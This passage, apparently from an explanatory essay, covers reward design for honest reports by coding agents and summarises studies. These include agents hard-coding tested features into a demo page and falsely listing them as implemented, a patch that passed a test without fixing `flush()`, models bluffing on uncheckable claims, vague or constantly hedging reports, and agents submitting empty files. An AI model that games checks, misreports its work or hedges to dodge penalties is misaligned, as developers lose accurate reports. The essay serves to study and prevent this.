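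The grader could also give no reward for an unsupported "all". The agent would then gain little from a claim that the checker can't confirm, even without a penalty. But many true claims would also go unrewarded, because in a language like Python the checker often can't establish that its list of callers is complete.

### Training on a claim that nobody can check

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models with a reward that has the same weakness. In one task, the model reads a short Python function and judges whether it is correct or buggy. "Buggy" earns r if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. "Correct" always earns b, because no test can confirm it, so the model can bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still earn b.

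If a model finds a valid failing input with probability p, and training rewards it r for finding one and b for bluffing, an honest attempt earns pr on average, which is more than the bluff earns when pr/b is above 1. One of the coding models had a p of 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the problems where bluffing earns a reward.

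Raising the reward for honesty too far taught the two coding models to call correct functions buggy. With pr/b at 2, they recognised correct functions about as often after training (79% and 78%) as before (80% and 74%). At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. An agent rewarded too much for admitting gaps might similarly report gaps in finished work, though nobody tested that here.

The reward has to depend on whether each answer is right, as well as being the right size on average. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start of training. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the real checker stayed honest, while all nine rewarded at random collapsed. The real checker made models better at finding valid proofs of their answers, which raised p. This suggests starting with a large reward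 and reducing it once p has risen. On one logic task, three runs that started this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that had the smaller reward from the start.

On another logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov examined the internal activations of collapsed models. A simple classifier, fitted before the training, could still tell the two kinds of problem apart, although the models now gave the same answer to both. In that setting, training had changed the models' answers more than their ability to distinguish the problems. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many settings were run only once. The thresholds can therefore guide reward design but probably won't carry over exactly to large coding agents.

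### Work that satisfies only the check

An agent can earn the reward by fixing only what the checker detects. In the billing program, an agent could pass a checker that searches for two-argument calls by adding `"USD"` to every such call.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed this in agents that had no further training but could run the tests while they worked. They asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library for another. They measured the result with 222 tests that ran on a demo page, which was supposed to use the library. The agent had no access to the tests in six runs, while in twelve it could run them and see which failed but could not see their code.

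Without access to the tests, the agent built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, it ran the tests in eleven of the twelve runs and passed 221 or 222 each time. But in seven of those runs, it had written at least one of the tested features directly into the demo page, and the library's version was unused or missing. The agent did not disclose this in its closing messages. In one, it listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented, although the project was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library.

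In half of the twelve runs, the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". GPT-5.5 ran the tests in two of its three runs with that prompt and built its solution around them both times. The rates mean little because they come from 18 runs of one task, but the result suggests that an instruction is a weak safeguard.

Ma and colleagues exposed the unused libraries by replacing parts of their code with code that does nothing and running the tests again. All 29 resizing tests still passed for one unused library, while 12 failed for a library that the demo used. A checker could test the billing program the same way by making the currency lookup return yen for every customer. Any call that still produced an invoice in dollars would not be using the lookup.

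However, somebody has to design such a check for each kind of request. Hiding the tests from the agent is another remedy, but it takes away useful feedback. The agents that worked without the tests left between 33 and 74 behaviours missing. A grader could let the agent see some tests and base part of the reward on others, which keeps some of the feedback but means writing more tests.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a smaller case in the web framework Django. A `flush()` method, which should send waiting output on immediately, did nothing. The model made every write send its output on instead of repairing `flush()`. The project's test passed because it only checked whether output had been sent on at some point. The patch also caused errors with output objects that had worked before. Gao detected that `flush()` still did nothing by clearing the record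 of earlier events just before calling it.

### Vague reports and constant hedging

An agent can also avoid penalties by writing reports too vague for the checker to refute. "Updated the invoice code as requested" doesn't claim to cover every caller or name any, so finding a missed caller doesn't directly contradict it. If every unrefuted claim gets a reward of 1, the agent gets as much for this sentence as for a careful list of the callers it updated.

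The remedy is to reward reports for being informative to the developer as well as true. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) does this for customer support agents. Its precision score measures how well the evidence available to the agent supports the agent's factual claims. Its coverage score measures how many of the useful claims in a human operator's reply also appear in the agent's answer. Agents invented fewer facts when coverage counted only the operator claims they could have verified.

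For the billing program, a grader could require the report to name the calls changed, the method used to find them and whatever remains unchecked. The vague sentence includes none of these. But somebody has to write these requirements for each kind of task, and an agent may learn to fill reports with true but trivial statements.

An agent can also avoid penalties by hedging about everything. In the invented scheme, a scoped claim always earns 0.5, so an agent that is often unsure may describe all its work as incomplete, or stop trying to finish it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a maze where an agent could try for a goal worth 1 or take a smaller reward at an easily reached safe square. With standard training methods and a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, the agent soon went there every time and stopped solving the maze. With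 one of the methods, every reward of 0.3 or more had that effect, while at 0.1 the agent almost stopped going to the safe square.

The collapse lasts because training works by comparing outcomes. Once the agent nearly always chooses the safe square, it almost never tries for the goal, so few attempts remain to show that the goal pays more. Arora and colleagues therefore changed what training maximises. If S is the probability of success, E is the probability of an error and c is the value of falling back, the new objective is

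(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

The logarithm of S falls steeply as S approaches zero, so training still strongly encourages an agent that has almost stopped succeeding to try. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed. It also solved 3.1 percentage points fewer problems, a drop of at least a seventh, because the model trained only to succeed solved at most 20.9%.

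A simpler remedy is to keep the reward for falling back below the model's current success rate. Arora and colleagues also tried this, and it avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the new objective. A grader can also lower the score when a report expresses doubt about work that the agent's log shows it finished and tested. That requires a checker that can recognise finished work, which is harder than finding a fault.

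### Penalties for true reports

If the checker treats every search match as a counterexample, training will penalise a true report just because a comment mentions the old function. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes this error in tests used as rewards, along with the opposite one, in which tests accept wrong work and so reinforce it.

In the invented scheme, even a low rate of false alarms can make hedging score better than truthfully claiming that everything is done. If the checker wrongly refutes a true "all" with probability f, an agent that is certain its work is complete averages 1 − f(1 + L) for saying so. With L at 11.5, the penalty a weak checker needs, this falls below the 0.5 the agent would earn by hedging once f exceeds 4%. With L at 1.5, f would have to exceed 20%.

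Training can also produce worse behaviour than hedging. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task), penalised models heavily when a detector flagged their code. With one detector, the share of attempts that submitted an empty file rose from 41% after 120 training steps to 74% after 240 and 90% after 360. Without a penalty, the share was 0% after 120 steps. This may be because the penalty on honest code outweighed the reward for passing the tests, which made it safer to submit nothing. Individual runs varied a lot, and with the study's own detector the share stayed between 17% and 26%.

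Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads an agent's report and log. It flagged 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, while the same model caught only 59.7% when given a general request to look for them. The detector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the other claims. At that rate, a report with six true claims would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. In one false alarm, an agent reported that installing a program's packages had created a certain file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

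These rates come from reports by agents that had not been trained against the detector, and Yang and colleagues warn that such training may teach agents to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates software environments, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from a model judge rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate. The detector also works from the agent's log, so it could flag that the billing agent had searched only for direct calls but could not identify the calls that search missed.

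A cautious grader would penalise a claim only if the checker can reproduce the counterexample, for instance by running the missed call and showing that it fails. This removes most false alarms but leaves more real misses unpenalised, because some calls, such as the one in the year-end job, are hard to trigger. If the requirement cut the checker's success rate from 50% to 25%, the penalty needed in the invented scheme would rise from 1.5 to 4.

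### Rewarding admissions of failure

OpenAI has trained models to admit failure more directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Others relied on broken tools or on information missing from the request. OpenAI then measured how often the reasoning version of GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, gave deceptive answers:

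| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is large, but the models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show how much of it came from this training. The tasks also differ from cases where an agent misses a caller, because an agent with no network access usually gets an error message, while an agent that overlooks an alias gets no sign that anything is wrong. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in most of the reviews they left incomplete.

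A second approach rewards honesty separately from the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training at OpenAI in which the model answers a request and then writes a second message, the confession. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer did so and notes any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the model's reward for the task.

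Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is the easiest way to earn this reward. If a false confession fools the judge half of the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time. The judge probably will, because it can easily confirm a specific fault once the model has pointed it out. They tested this with a deliberately weak judge and a task that required alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at noticing failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge assessed them.

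An agent could confess how it built its list of callers even if it doesn't know what the list omits. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose. They also warn that a model may answer only the questions it is asked. The confession instructions should therefore require the agent to list the searches it ran, the files they skipped and the kinds of call they can't find. The confession reward doesn't affect the closing message, which can still say "all", so the developer would need to see the confession too.

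### Rewarding accuracy about scope

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that directly rewards a coding agent for accurately describing what its work covered, though one may exist. Yang and colleagues propose training on feedback about individual claims and note that its effect is untested.

One result suggests that rewarding correct verdicts would not be enough. Gao gave two models records of 16 software checks, sometimes with part of the record missing, and asked what the checks had shown. The models delivered 122 of 128 planned answers, all with correct verdicts. But 16 answers misreported facts from the record, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the record allowed. That left 95 of the 128 with accurate facts and no excessive claims. A reward based only on the verdict would have scored all 122 answers equally.

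A related method rewards a model for stating how confident it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the version by Damani and colleagues, in which the model gives a confidence c between 0 and 1 with its answer and earns

a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. If an agent's claim of "all" is true 60% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.6 costs it 0.24 on average and stating 1 costs it 0.4.

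This depends on an accurate checker. If the checker overlooks half of the misses, the agent's claims seem true 80% of the time, and training teaches it to state a confidence of 0.8. The developer also can't tell from a single number where to look for the missed callers.

In a direct experiment, researchers would use tasks where they know every place that needs a change. They would give the same credit for the same work and vary only the reward for the report. They could then measure on new tasks whether reports became more accurate and whether agents still finished as much work.

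### A scoped claim about `send_invoice`

Yang and colleagues show how to reword an overclaim while still reporting the progress behind it. In their example, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested its startup with a simulated client, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. They reword the claim to say that the test with the simulated client succeeded and that startup in the real program still has to be checked.

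Suppose an agent working on the billing program had found and corrected every caller except the two that use names built at run time. It could report:

> At the commit proposed for release, 48 calls to `send_invoice` pass the invoiced customer's billing currency. The list of calls comes from a reference lookup, a text search that included ignored files, and a reading of the dispatch tables that contain the function. It includes one call in a generated file, which the updated build script writes correctly. For each call, a test with a euro customer failed on the old code and passes on the new code. Two other expressions build a function's name at run time and may also call `send_invoice`. They still pass two arguments, so any such call will fail. The search did not cover other repositories that import the billing code. The example in the manual still shows the old form.

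The checker can test every statement in the first paragraph, and one wrong currency among the 48 calls would refute the paragraph. If all the calls pass, the verdict is "complete over a listed domain". If the agent had written "updated all callers" instead, the verdict would be "refuted" if the checker ran either expression with a value that selects `send_invoice`, and "unsupported" otherwise.

The two unfinished calls should still lower the score for the work, since the agent could have looked up the possible names in the database. Otherwise, agents would learn to describe gaps instead of closing them. A report that "some callers may remain, so please review the change" should score lower than the scoped claim, because it is true of almost any change and gives neither the checker nor the developer anything specific to look at.
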